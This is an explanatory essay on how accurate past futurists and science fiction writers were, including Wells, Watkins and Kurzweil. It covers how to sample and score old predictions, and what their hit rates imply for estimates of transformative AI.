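# How often futurists and science fiction have been right, and what that says about transformative AI

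## Why the record of past predictions matters for AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People who expect it within decades cite trends in computing and economic growth, surveys of researchers, and arguments about what machines could learn to do. Many doubters point to past predictions instead of disputing each point. Writers have predicted technological upheavals for more than a century, and many of those upheavals never came. Anyone can check part of this record because many of the dates those writers named have passed.

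In a February 2022 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Are nuclear weapons or Rogue AI the more dangerous risk?*, the economist Tyler Cowen ranked nuclear war far above AI that escapes human control. Nuclear weapons already exist and work, whereas the danger from AI depends on technical progress that Cowen would not take for granted over any period, and for most of history economies did not grow at all. Cowen then asked, "how good were past thinkers at predicting the future?" and ruled out answering by picking thinkers known for a few large successes. Articles and anthologies repeat the predictions that came true, while the rest are forgotten, so an impression based on remembered names overstates how accurate past thinkers were. Judging a group by the members people still remember is called survivorship bias.

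Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, replied to Cowen first in an email, which Cowen published as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022). It lists several lines of evidence, including comparisons between computers and biological brains, expert surveys, the forecasting site Metaculus and simple extrapolations of economic growth. Karnofsky could not see how anyone got below a probability of about one third for transformative AI this century. These arguments do not address Cowen's doubt about whether people can reason reliably about the distant future at all. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky's second reply, from June 2022, does address it. Karnofsky explains there that even someone who finds no particular weakness in an argument about the long-run future may distrust people's ability to make such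 arguments, and may prefer to work on reducing suffering today. To test whether that distrust is justified, Karnofsky commissioned a count of old predictions by three science fiction writers known for their stories rather than their accuracy, and judged the result "fine".

### From a hit rate to a probability

To judge a claim about AI from past predictions, an evaluator first measures a hit rate, the share of scored predictions that came true. Only resolved predictions count, meaning those whose date has passed and which someone can judge true or false. The evaluator then treats these predictions as a reference class, a set of past cases to compare with a new one, here the claim that transformative AI will arrive by some year. The share of the reference class that came true is its base rate, which the evaluator uses as the starting probability for the new claim. If 40 out of 100 resolved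 predictions of large technical change came true, the claim about AI starts at 40%, before the evaluator considers any arguments about AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* defines reference class forecasting in the same way, as computing the probability of an event from how often similar events occurred in similar situations.

Anyone evaluating the record has to sample past predictions without regard to how they turned out, score each one against what happened, and compare the score with what a simple method would have achieved on the same predictions. They then have to weigh the result together with the other evidence about AI.

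In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, the pseudonymous taw uses the record of past predictions to argue against a technological singularity (runaway progress driven by machine intelligence). Taw places belief in the singularity among all beliefs in the "coming of a new world". Taw writes that this class is huge and has a success rate of 0%, so the singularity deserves a very low probability, whatever its advocates say about the details.

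### Which writings can have a hit rate

Calculating a hit rate requires predictions, and much writing about the future contains none. A novelist who describes thinking machines, for example, has not claimed that anyone will build them. The evaluators Karnofsky commissioned left fiction out of their count and used only essays, books and interviews.

Futurists make claims about the future, but usually without probabilities and often without dates. In an early example, the historian Henry Adams derived a general "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled, and in 1909 he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). Adams gave a date, as many futurists do not, but a scorer would still have to decide what counts as a straight line to infinity and could not know how sure Adams was.

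A forecast, in the strict sense, gives both a date and a probability. In 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, as Muehlhauser notes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. That forecast's horizon, the time between when it was made and the date it is about, is 20 years. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives its date and probability in the title (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks). If the two mean roughly the same thing by "transformative", they contradict each other, because a 10% chance by 2036 implies at least a 10% chance by 2043. If two pieces of futurism called the same event "likely" and "remote" without giving dates or probabilities, nobody could establish whether they contradicted each other.

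The sorting into fiction and nonfiction applies to texts rather than people. Vernor Vinge wrote science fiction, but he also published a statement in 1983 that the singularity was inevitable and a paper for NASA on the same subject ten years later. Only the nonfiction belongs in the total number of predictions used to calculate an accuracy rate.

### Where the measurement can fail

Even among genuine claims, the hit rate may be hard to establish. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on predictions with horizons of ten years or more and concluded that past exercises teach little, partly because of vague wording. One prediction from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would count, or one that beat people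 at chess. The answer depends on how strict the scorer is.

A forecaster's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which predictions are counted and how they are scored. Of the predictions the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999, evaluations that Karnofsky cites found about as many true as false for 2009, but almost three false for every true one for 2019. Dan Luu's *futurist predictions* puts Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. A reader learns very little about Kurzweil from any one of these figures without the list of predictions and the scoring rule behind it.

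The claim about AI is vague in the same way as the old predictions. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to. Muehlhauser tried to show the size of that change by charting six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The industrial revolution stands out on the charts more than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. The comparison therefore excludes the much smaller changes that people usually mean by a "fourth industrial revolution", but it does not set a threshold for judging whether the forecast for 2036 is true.

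### Whether the old predictions resemble the new claim

The choice of reference class affects the answer more than any refinement in the scoring. A commenter on taw's post put the scepticism itself in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, gave that class a success rate of zero too, and invited taw to respond in a game of "Reference Class Tennis". Another commenter, Roko, asked why the method works at all, and suggested that cases with visible features in common presumably also tend to share the hidden features that determine how things turn out. If so, the method is only as good as that correlation, and a class defined by a surface likeness, such as people expecting a new world, may group together things with quite different causes.

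One test offered in the same discussion for whether past cases are a guide to a new one is that they should differ from it no more than they differ from each other. Estimates of how long Christmas shopping will take easily pass this test, but transformative AI probably does not. A critic in the thread complained that taw's rule amounts to saying that nothing ever happens for the first time, which would have ruled out the aeroplane. A commenter called patrissimo replied that the critic was picking out the rare times something unusual did happen and forgetting the many times someone promised a marvel and nothing came of it. This is the same point Cowen makes about selection. It is fair, but it supports a low probability rather than a negligible one.

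How far the choice can move a number is visible in work by Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, who collected base rates for a narrower question, whether superhuman AGI will cause human extinction by 2070. Depending on how one chooses and combines the classes, the starting probability falls anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Two of the classes show where the spread comes from:

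- Other alleged threats to human survival, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics, give a weighted average of about 0.005% over fifty years.
- Species that faced the arrival of a much more capable species went extinct at a weighted average of 6.7%, more than a thousand times as high.

Freitas-Groff still thinks the exercise has some use. Some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing them shows which analogy a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure.

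These are classes of events, however, and Cowen asked about predictions. The rate at which major inventions transform society can differ greatly from the rate at which people who announce such a transformation turn out to be right, because people do not announce inventions at random. A futurist's hit rate measures only the second, and it applies to AI only if people arrive at today's claims in a similar way to the old ones. Karnofsky thinks today's methods are better. The science fiction writers mostly made casual guesses, whereas recent forecasts of transformative AI draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers, reports that took thousands of hours, and training in the use of probabilities. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is thin. Muehlhauser found very few studies designed to show which practices make forecasts more accurate, and the best-known forecasting tournament,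 the Good Judgment Project, mostly asked about events one to six months away.

For Our Posterity's *response to tyler cowen on ai risk* chooses the class differently. It argues that the people who correctly predicted recent AI progress are the same people who now worry about controlling AI, so their record is the one that counts. Relevance is a good reason to prefer forecasters of AI to forecasters of moon bases, but the response picks its forecasters by their success, which Cowen's condition rules out. Meeting the condition would require starting from everyone who made a checkable claim about AI before the progress came, and counting the misses too.

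### Whether the rate can serve as a probability

Even if the hit rate is sound and the class well chosen, the rate may still mislead as a starting probability, because it mixes easy claims with hard ones and doesn't reflect how sure the forecasters were. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and results. Of the claims that a well-calibrated forecaster makes with 70% confidence, about 70% come true. In Muehlhauser's example, a forecaster who gets 50% right is well calibrated if they stated each claim with 50% confidence, but badly overconfident if they stated each with 90%. Past futurists could have been badly overconfident and still have known something about the future.

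A success rate of zero in past cases doesn't prove that the probability is zero, especially when there are few cases. Freitas-Groff considers inventions that once seemed to threaten human survival, none of which has ended it, and applies a standard Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. After *k* successes in *n* cases, this gives an estimate of (*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1). With no successes, the estimate is 0.5/21, or about 2.4%, for 20 cases and about 0.25% for 200. In the comments, taw accepts that the argument yields probabilities, not certainties, and that a small class leaves more room for extreme events than a large one.

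A poor record for futurists does not mean that their opponents have a good one. Fisher and Severini separate strong sceptics, who reject long-term prediction of technology or give it little weight, from weak sceptics, who make rival predictions. The philosopher Margaret Boden is a strong sceptic. Theodore Modis, a weak sceptic, holds that growth which looks exponential will flatten into an S-shaped curve. In 2005 Modis fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%; in the United States it is now near 92%. Modis had called the figure notional, but the gap illustrates how hard such predictions are. A low success rate for long-range predictions supports Boden's position but not that of Modis, whose own predictions count towards that rate. Even *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* warns that showing a technology will not arrive means ruling out every possible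 form of it, including forms that nobody has yet imagined.

### Moving from the starting probability

Freitas-Groff recommends starting with a base rate and adjusting it by the odds that further arguments imply. The adjustment uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a certain trend in computing would have a 60% chance of appearing if transformative AI were coming by a given date, and a 20% chance if it were not. The likelihood ratio for the trend is then 60/20, or 3.

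The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which set the probability that a claim is true against the probability that it is false. A starting probability, or prior, of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by the ratio gives the new odds:

(1 : 9) × 3 = 3 : 9 = 1 : 3

Odds of 1 to 3 mean one chance in four, so the probability has risen from 10% to 25%. A ratio of 1 would have left it at 10%, and a ratio of one third would have lowered it to about 3.6%.

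The same arithmetic shows that a hit rate's value as evidence depends on how often claims of that kind come true anyway. Suppose a futurist endorses some claims of a kind that come true 10% of the time, and is right about half of them. The endorsement raises a claim's odds from 1:9 to 1:1, a likelihood ratio of 9. If another futurist is also right half the time, but endorses only claims of a kind that come true half the time, the endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate. To tell the two futurists apart, an evaluator needs a baseline, the score that a simple method such as a guess or a trend line would have got on the same questions. Muehlhauser found that most long-range forecasting exercises do not allow one.

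## Choosing which predictions to count

A hit rate depends on which predictions the evaluator counts. If the evaluator takes old predictions from anthologies and magazine features, the survivorship bias that Cowen warned about distorts the sample before scoring begins.

### Where survivorship bias enters

People remember some forecasters and forget the rest, so the mistakes of the forgotten ones don't get counted. The Saturday Evening Post (2011) remarks that readers soon forget most of the forecasts that appear each New Year, then singles out one forecaster from 1900 as someone who "deserves to be remembered".

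Authors also choose which of their own predictions to repeat. Luu imagines a futurist who has made 500 predictions and is right 4% of the time. This person could advertise 20 successes, and almost nobody would check the other 480. Luu found a milder case in the futurist Patrick Dixon, who in 2015 listed trends that his 1998 book had predicted correctly. He left out failures, such as its prediction that small, mostly family-owned firms would create most new wealth. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), an article by a professional futurist, describes people who complain that nobody listened to their one correct prediction but don't mention the dozens that failed.

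Finally, when something important happens, people look for whoever predicted it. Some credit the designer Buckminster Fuller with predicting Bitcoin, because he once said that the future would have an energy-based accounting system for wealth, and mining Bitcoin uses energy. Luu went back to the interview and found that Fuller's system hardly resembles Bitcoin. Anyone who searches enough old writing will find a match for almost any event. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record*, a LessWrong post, says that magazines printed so much pulp science fiction, of so many kinds, that some story fits nearly every later invention.

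Collectors like spectacular failures too, so remembered predictions can also make past forecasters look less accurate than they were. *The Wonderful Future that Never Was*, by the science fiction author Greg Benford, collects predictions from the magazine *Popular Mechanics*, including a personal helicopter that lands on the lawn and cookie dough made from sawdust flour. Wang concludes from the book, in *Technological predictions*, that most predictions made before 1950 came true and most later ones did not, except in communications. That pattern may reflect the magazine's real record or what Benford found entertaining. Wang admits that a picture book offers no "systematic rigor".

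### How many good records luck produces

Suppose that 1,000 people each make 20 predictions, that every prediction has a 10% chance of coming true independently of the others, and that nobody has any special insight. The average person gets two right. The probability of exactly *k* hits is

C(20, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(20 − *k*)

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* predictions out of 20. Multiplying by 1,000 gives the expected number of people with each score:

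| Hits out of 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 122 | 270 | 285 | 190 | 90 | 32 | 11 |

About 11 people therefore have a hit rate of 30% or more, at least three times the true chance of success, by luck alone. A magazine that profiled these 11 people and quoted only their hits would print about 70 correct predictions, although about 18,000 of the 20,000 predictions failed. On their next 20 predictions, the same 11 people would average two hits each.

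If an evaluator names one person before the results come in and that person gets six predictions right, luck is a poor explanation, because it produces such a score only about 1% of the time. But luck can easily explain the score if the evaluator picked the best of 1,000 records after seeing the results. The evaluator can address this problem by checking predictions the person made after being picked. Luu relies on such predictions to defend the record of the software engineer Steve Yegge, who stayed accurate after Luu first noticed his successes.

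Real predictions are rarely independent, which makes lucky records more common. Wang points out that many of the failed *Popular Mechanics* predictions might have come true if nuclear power had made energy extremely cheap, as many people in the 1950s expected. An author who bases 20 predictions on one such assumption will tend to get many right or nearly all wrong. In the extreme case, where each person's 20 predictions are either all right or all wrong, about 100 of the 1,000 people get all 20 right.

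### Ways of drawing the sample

Evaluators can reduce these biases by letting a rule choose the predictions, but every rule leaves something out.

| Sample | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A closed list from one book | Every prediction the author put on the list | The author's other predictions, and all other authors |
| Everything in an author's nonfiction | Claims in essays, books and interviews, including forgotten ones | Fiction, lost texts, and authors who wrote only stories |
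| An outside list of names | People whom somebody else chose for another purpose | Forecasters too obscure for the list |
| A database built from many documents | Forecasts that match a written search rule | Private or secret forecasts, and archives nobody searched |
| A random sample of old newspapers | Predictions by anyone a newspaper printed, famous or not | Technical forecasts that editors ignored, and papers nobody kept |

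A closed list of predictions, such as the one in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967), fixes which predictions count before anyone knows the results. The evaluator still has to justify the choice of book. Evaluators can also score the same list differently. Luu's 7% for Kurzweil comes from the same Wikipedia list that a supporter had cited for a claimed 86%.

Many books don't list their predictions, so the evaluator has to extract them. For *Visions* (1997), by the physicist Michio Kaku, Luu scored the predictions from the first page to somewhere in the middle and skipped statements that something "may" happen, which no outcome could prove wrong. Scoring one continuous stretch left out the later chapters but kept Luu from choosing predictions selectively.

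Searching all of an author's nonfiction turns up even the predictions that the author would rather forget. Arb Research, which carried out Karnofsky's count, did this for Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. This removes most of the bias that comes from people quoting some predictions more than others, but not the bias that comes from their remembering some authors more than others. Choosing writers who are famous for their stories reduces the second bias, as long as their fame owes little to a reputation for foresight. If one writer made 300 predictions and another made 30, a pooled hit rate mostly reflects the first writer's record, so an evaluator should also give each author's rate.

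Luu took names from an outside source, Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and excluded six people on it. For example, the physicist Stephen Hawking's predictions were mostly too far ahead to judge, and Luu could not easily find any by Thorkil Kristensen in English. John Zerzan seemed to be campaigning for political change rather than predicting it. These are sensible reasons, but an evaluator who sees the predictions before excluding people could remove anyone whose record was inconvenient. Readers can check for this only if the evaluator names everyone excluded, as Luu did.

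None of the remaining futurists had a good record, so Luu added, from memory, several people who did, including Yegge, the economist Bryan Caplan and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s. Luu did this to compare methods that worked with methods that did not, and acknowledges that the choice may introduce bias. Their records can suggest what good forecasters do, but not how often people who work that way succeed, because Luu did not look for similar people who had failed.

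Requiring clear predictions also changes the sample. *Welcome to the Future* graded only concrete predictions about the start of the twenty-first century. That excluded Nostradamus, whose verse is too vague to judge, and Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock* but avoided plain predictions. Vague authors therefore avoid a bad score, and the hit rate describes only people who were willing to be specific.

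Databases and newspaper samples are the best protection against remembering only successful authors, because they also include forgotten ones, but they take the most work. To sample newspapers, an evaluator would draw dates and page numbers at random, read each page in full and record every claim about the future. Many of these claims would concern next month's election or harvest and have little bearing on transformative technology. A database can focus on technology, but its builders have to notice when several documents repeat the same forecast to avoid counting it more than once.

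### Wells's *Anticipations*

H. G. Wells's *Anticipations*, first published in 1901, is one of the most admired books of predictions. Wells observed that earlier forecasts had nearly always been written as fiction, and he offered a "sincerely intended forecast" of the new century instead. The opening chapter predicts motor trucks, private cars able to travel 300 miles in a day, and special roads that keep opposing traffic apart and cross one another by bridges.

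The best-known score for the book, reported in The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, comes from a 2007 article in *The Futurist* by Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst. He judged about 80% of the book's predictions at least partly right and 60% "extremely accurate". The 80% includes predictions that were only partly right or came true at the wrong time.

Crabtree went through the whole book and counted its failures. Wells expected democracy to collapse and submarines to be useless, and thought aircraft would make no important difference to transport. A score that includes these mistakes is much more informative than a page of quotations. But *Anticipations* has no numbered list of predictions, so Crabtree had to decide what counted as one. Crabtree calls this partly a matter of judgement in the full article, which a Spanish-language blog reposted as *las mas importantes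 predicciones de h g* (2009). An evaluator could count the special roads as one success, or count the surface, the divided traffic and the bridges separately. Splitting up the naval chapter would lower the score, because Wells was wrong both about submarines and about small ships that would fight by ramming.

Crabtree both divided up the predictions and judged them, sometimes generously. Wells expected about 40 million people in New York and 20 million in London, whereas Crabtree gives the actual figures as 19 million and a little over 8 million. Crabtree considers errors of this size not so bad for a forecast made a century ahead, but a second scorer might well disagree.

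*Anticipations* was also a famous book by a famous author, not a random pick from the predictive books of its time, and Crabtree calls its forecasts "remarkable" in the article's title. Crabtree also praises two of Wells's later novels, one from 1914 with atomic bombs dropped from aircraft and one from 1933 with a world war starting in 1940. Neither prediction is included in the 80%, and Crabtree does not count what else Wells's later works got wrong. The score is reasonable evidence that this one book did well under a lenient reading, but very little evidence of how often educated people in 1901 could foresee the century.

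### Watkins's predictions for the year 2000

In December 1900 the *Ladies' Home Journal* printed *What May Happen in the Next Hundred Years*, by John Elfreth Watkins, a civil engineer and former Smithsonian curator. Watkins expected photographs of a battle in China to reach newspapers within an hour, and a man in the middle of the Atlantic to speak by wireless telephone to his wife in Chicago. He also expected pneumatic tubes to deliver parcels and the letters C, X and Q to disappear from everyday use.

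The Spokesman-Review's *1900 Prophet Pegged Some Things Right Today* reproduces a preface in which Watkins says he got these predictions by asking leading experts about their own fields and transcribing their answers. He doesn't name the experts. Jeff Nilsson, history editor of the *Saturday Evening Post*, told NPR (2012) that Watkins still deserves credit for choosing among their ideas, since he had surely heard wild ones and ignored them. If so, that selection is legitimate and part of the skill an evaluator wants to measure, because Watkins made it before anyone knew the outcomes.

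Modern readers picked out Watkins's article after its predictions could be checked. The Spokesman-Review's headline highlights the correct ones. Scientific American's *Remembrance of Things Future* discusses the article because a friend had sent it to the columnist. The *Saturday Evening Post* found it in the archive of its sister magazine and presented Watkins as unusually far-sighted. These pieces don't show how many similar articles from around 1900 did worse.

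Modern accounts differ on how many predictions *Ladies' Home Journal* published in 1900. Open Culture's *In 1900, Ladies’ Home Journal Publishes 28 Predictions for the Year 2000* (2013) lists 28, Mental Floss' *Fact Check* lists 26, and the Long Now Foundation's *100 year old predictions from 1900* lists 25. The Long Now Foundation also warns that each prediction combines ideas that are not entirely related. One, for example, covers both the growth in Americans' height and their life expectancy.

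The scorers were journalists writing short features, and they sometimes reached opposite verdicts. Watkins predicted that cars would become cheaper than horses were in 1900. The Saturday Evening Post put the price of a work horse at $225 to $250, or about $6,400 in modern money, and called the prediction just barely true because that would buy a cheap new car. Mental Floss compared a horse price of about $60 with the price of an average new car in 2000 and called the prediction false. Mental Floss comments on every item but gives no total. The Saturday Evening Post's writer explained below the article that there had been no room for all the predictions, and credited Watkins with foreseeing the aeroplane. But in the passage quoted as support, Watkins predicted that "air-ships" would not successfully compete with ships and surface vehicles for passengers or freight.

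### What share of the real changes had anyone predicted?

An evaluator can start from the large changes that happened, rather than from the predictions, and ask what share of them somebody had predicted. That share is the coverage of a set of predictions.

Suppose an author makes ten predictions about a century and eight come true. A historian separately lists the century's 50 largest changes, and five of the author's correct predictions match items on the list. The hit rate is 8/10, or 80%, but the coverage is 5/50, or 10%. The two figures can differ this much because the hit rate doesn't count changes the author said nothing about. Caution can even raise the hit rate. Caplan reports winning 23 of 23 bets, mostly by betting against other people's unrealistic claims. Luu notes that someone using this method will never predict a big change until it is already very likely.

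Crabtree admits that *Anticipations* missed many of the century's most important technical developments. It gives no hint that women would enter paid work in numbers close to men's, and it leaves out the influence of Islam and other world religions. Watkins described giant guns and aerial warships. Nilsson told NPR that he described no world wars, epidemics or social unrest. Wang finds that the *Popular Mechanics* writers did not foresee mobile phones, the internet or modern software, even though communications was their best subject. One commenter on *Futurism’s Track Record* considers such omissions worse than false alarms, and lists home computers, the web, antibiotics and the fall of the Soviet Union.

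Another commenter replied that Murray Leinster's 1946 story "A Logic Named Joe" had described networked home computers. But if a single story anywhere is enough to count a change as predicted, coverage rises towards 100% because people have written so much. To make the figure useful, an evaluator has to fix the body of writing in advance, take the list of changes from someone who was not looking for predictions, such as a general historian, and decide how close a match must be. The evaluator should then calculate the hit rate from the same body of writing, so that a writer who predicts everything gets credit for coverage but is marked down for the misses.

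For a change that people have already predicted, such as transformative AI, the relevant figure is the hit rate. Low coverage would mean that large changes often arrive without warning. That would be a reason to expect AI to have effects nobody has predicted, but not a reason to believe or disbelieve the predictions already made.

### A checklist for judging a sample

- Did the evaluator write down the selection rule before scoring, precisely enough for a second person to collect the same predictions? Since evaluators often know the outcomes already, a rule that uses random dates or pages is safer than one that uses topics.
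- Why did the evaluator choose this author or text? If a famous success was the reason, score only predictions that played no part in the choice.
- How many similar authors could the evaluator have chosen instead?
- Does the evaluator list everything left out, with reasons?
- Did the evaluator decide how to divide bundled predictions before judging them?
- Did somebody other than the person who chose the sample also score it?
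- Is the result a hit rate or a measure of coverage?

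## Scoring a prediction as right or wrong

People who have scored Ray Kurzweil's predictions have put the share that came true anywhere from 3% to 94%.

The two highest figures are Kurzweil's own. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) reports that early that year he counted 108 predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and called 102 of them entirely or essentially correct. That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions in the same book and put 127 in those two categories. The second count is the source of the 86% that his admirers quote. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, uses it in the title of Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*.

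Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted an outside check on Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided them into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each from 1 (true) through 3 (cannot decide) to 5 (false). A second group did the same on Youtopia, a site where people earned points for good works. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019.

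| Scorer | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% entirely or essentially correct |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% entirely or essentially correct |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 172 for 2009 | 42% of ratings true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | The same material | 30% true or weakly true, 57% false or weakly false |
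| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 12% of ratings "true", 52% "false" |
| Luu, averaging the 2020 ratings | The same 105 | 3% "true", 30% "false" |
| Luu's own scoring, 2022 | 59 from Wikipedia, for dates up to 2019 | 7% right |

### What counts as a prediction

Arb Research counted the statement that the computer's power to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest" as a correct prediction. Luu, who skipped "may" statements in Kaku's book, would have left it out. A scorer can safely leave out all such statements or count all of them, but counting them only when the event occurs hides the misses.

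"May well" is harder to score than "may", because most readers take it to mean "fairly likely". As Muehlhauser points out, people use words such as "possibly" and "likely" for very different degrees of confidence, so if an evaluator scored the phrase by giving it a fixed probability, the number would be the evaluator's and not the author's.

In the main text of his book, Kurzweil suggests only that angiogenesis inhibitors, a class of drugs, would help to reduce cancer. But in a playful dialogue in the same book, an interviewer from the future tells him that these drugs have stopped most cancers from being major killers, and he answers that he hadn't been willing to predict that. IEEE Spectrum calls this having it both ways. A scorer should count only the modest claim, even if the bold one eventually comes true.

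The number of predictions also depends on how the evaluator divides the text, as with the special roads in Wells's book. Kurzweil's second list has 39 more entries than his first but only 25 more successes. One of Armstrong's volunteers complained about two statements, that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would remain mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Scored separately, they give a hit rate of 50%, though the second only qualifies the first and would have been true if nothing had changed.

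### Reading vague wording

Muehlhauser collected old forecasts that a scorer can check. One from 1980 was that world population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. One from 1972 was that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000.

Even these predictions need a margin of error. Carbon dioxide measured at Mauna Loa in Hawaii rose from about 327 parts per million in 1972 to 370 in 2000. The forecast missed the 2000 level by less than 3%, but it overstated the rise by about a quarter, predicting 53 parts per million when the actual rise was 43. The error in the rise is the better measure, because anyone could have got near the level by assuming that nothing would change.

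Other forecasts on Muehlhauser's list can be read in more than one way. One from 1964 was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be operating between 1971 and 1991. If wide access means thousands of users, the forecast came true in a different decade than if it means millions or billions. Another was that there would be "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate a reliable forecast must be.

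Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to score. A 1967 forecast predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over. They also checked a forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but they had figures only for other years and had to estimate the number for 2000.

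Muehlhauser notes that a scorer can still judge a vague forecast if every reasonable reading gives the same verdict. This suggests marking a prediction right if it is true on all reasonable readings, wrong if it is false on all of them, and ambiguous otherwise. The evaluator then has to say how to count the ambiguous ones. In Armstrong's 2013 results, 42% of ratings were on the true side, 46% on the false side and about 12% undecided. Leaving out the undecided ratings gives a hit rate of 48% (42/88), counting them as failures gives 42%, and counting them as successes gives 54%. Near misses raise the same question. Karnofsky leaves them out of the hit rate, while Luu counts them as misses.

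Kurzweil's defence of his score shows how much a reading can do.

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil's verdict | A critic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Computers with sharp displays range from rings, pins and credit cards to thin books | Essentially correct: e-readers exist, and an iPod nano is not much larger than a credit card | Wrong (Luu): only the book-sized ones existed, and the prediction names them all |
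| Three-dimensional chips are commonly used | Correct: most chips of certain kinds, such as image sensors, use vertical stacking | Wrong (IEEE Spectrum): they were a niche product |
| Displays in eyeglasses project images into the eye | Correct: some exist, and he never said they would be common | Wrong (Luu): pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999 |
| People typically have a dozen networked computers on and around them | Essentially correct, counting printers, cameras and the separate cores of one processor | Doubtful (IEEE Spectrum): beyond a phone and its earpiece, few devices were networked |

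He reads "commonly" loosely in the second row but relies on the exact wording in the third. Either approach would be defensible if he used it throughout. A scorer should also reject any reading on which the prediction was already true when the author made it. IEEE Spectrum provides a good example in its discussion of a February 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. If he meant only that phones and other small devices would take over many of their functions, that had largely happened before he spoke, since the BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had come out in 2002.

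Strict readings can mislead as well. Luu marked the prediction that neural networks "and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019 as wrong, because both parts had to be true. Genetic algorithms (programs that improve solutions by imitating natural selection) had remained a minor technique. But neural networks were transforming computing by 2019, so marking the whole prediction wrong hides that its more important half was right. Luu also set aside a technically true claim about the speed of a $1,000 computer as undefined, and didn't look up three others, including one about nanotechnology, because the record was already so poor. Including the doubtful cases that Luu thought could arguably count raises the score from 4 of 59 to 7 of 62, or 11%.

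Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7% therefore differ partly because Kurzweil read his own predictions generously and Luu read them severely, and partly because they scored different predictions. All of Kurzweil's 147 concern 2009, whereas the Wikipedia list that Luu scored has many entries for 2019, and predictions for that year also did worse when Armstrong's volunteers scored them. The 2013 exercise is the fairest check on the 86% because it covers predictions for the same year from the same book, and its figure is at most half as high.

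### Predictions that come true late

Kurzweil counted 127 of his 147 predictions as successes, but 12 of those had not come true by the end of 2009. He called them "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a year or two and had made his predictions by decade. Without them, his score falls to 115 of 147, or 78%. He was also lenient about a prediction that a supercomputer would reach 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, pointing out that IBM would have such a machine running in 2012.

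Kurzweil uses a bet to argue for tolerance in scoring predictions. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor staked $20,000 on whether, by 2029, a computer would pass the Turing test by passing as human in conversation. If a machine failed in 2029 and passed in 2033, Kapor would win the money, but Kurzweil thinks his own view of the future would be proved essentially right, because his critics expect such a machine centuries later or never.

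This is reasonable as a comparison of two people's views, but it doesn't make a wrong prediction right. Kurzweil himself told Fortune (2017) that many futurists lack a good method for predicting when things will happen, and that he studied trends because timing matters in everything from investing to romance. In the same interview, he named self-driving cars by 2009 as a prediction that failed. A company that had built its plans around that date would have gained little from the prediction coming true later.

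An evaluator can allow for lateness by fixing a tolerance before scoring, perhaps a quarter of the horizon. A prediction made in 1999 for 2009 would get two and a half years either way, and one for 2019 would get five. Without a limit, a claim that some technology will exist can only move from wrong to right as the years pass, so the hit rate rises however poor the forecaster's timing was. Forecasters can make scoring easier by labeling their dates. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave each prediction he made in January 2018 a label such as "no earlier than" or "by" a certain date, and sometimes both (Brooks 2023). An event can therefore count against him by coming too early as well as too late.

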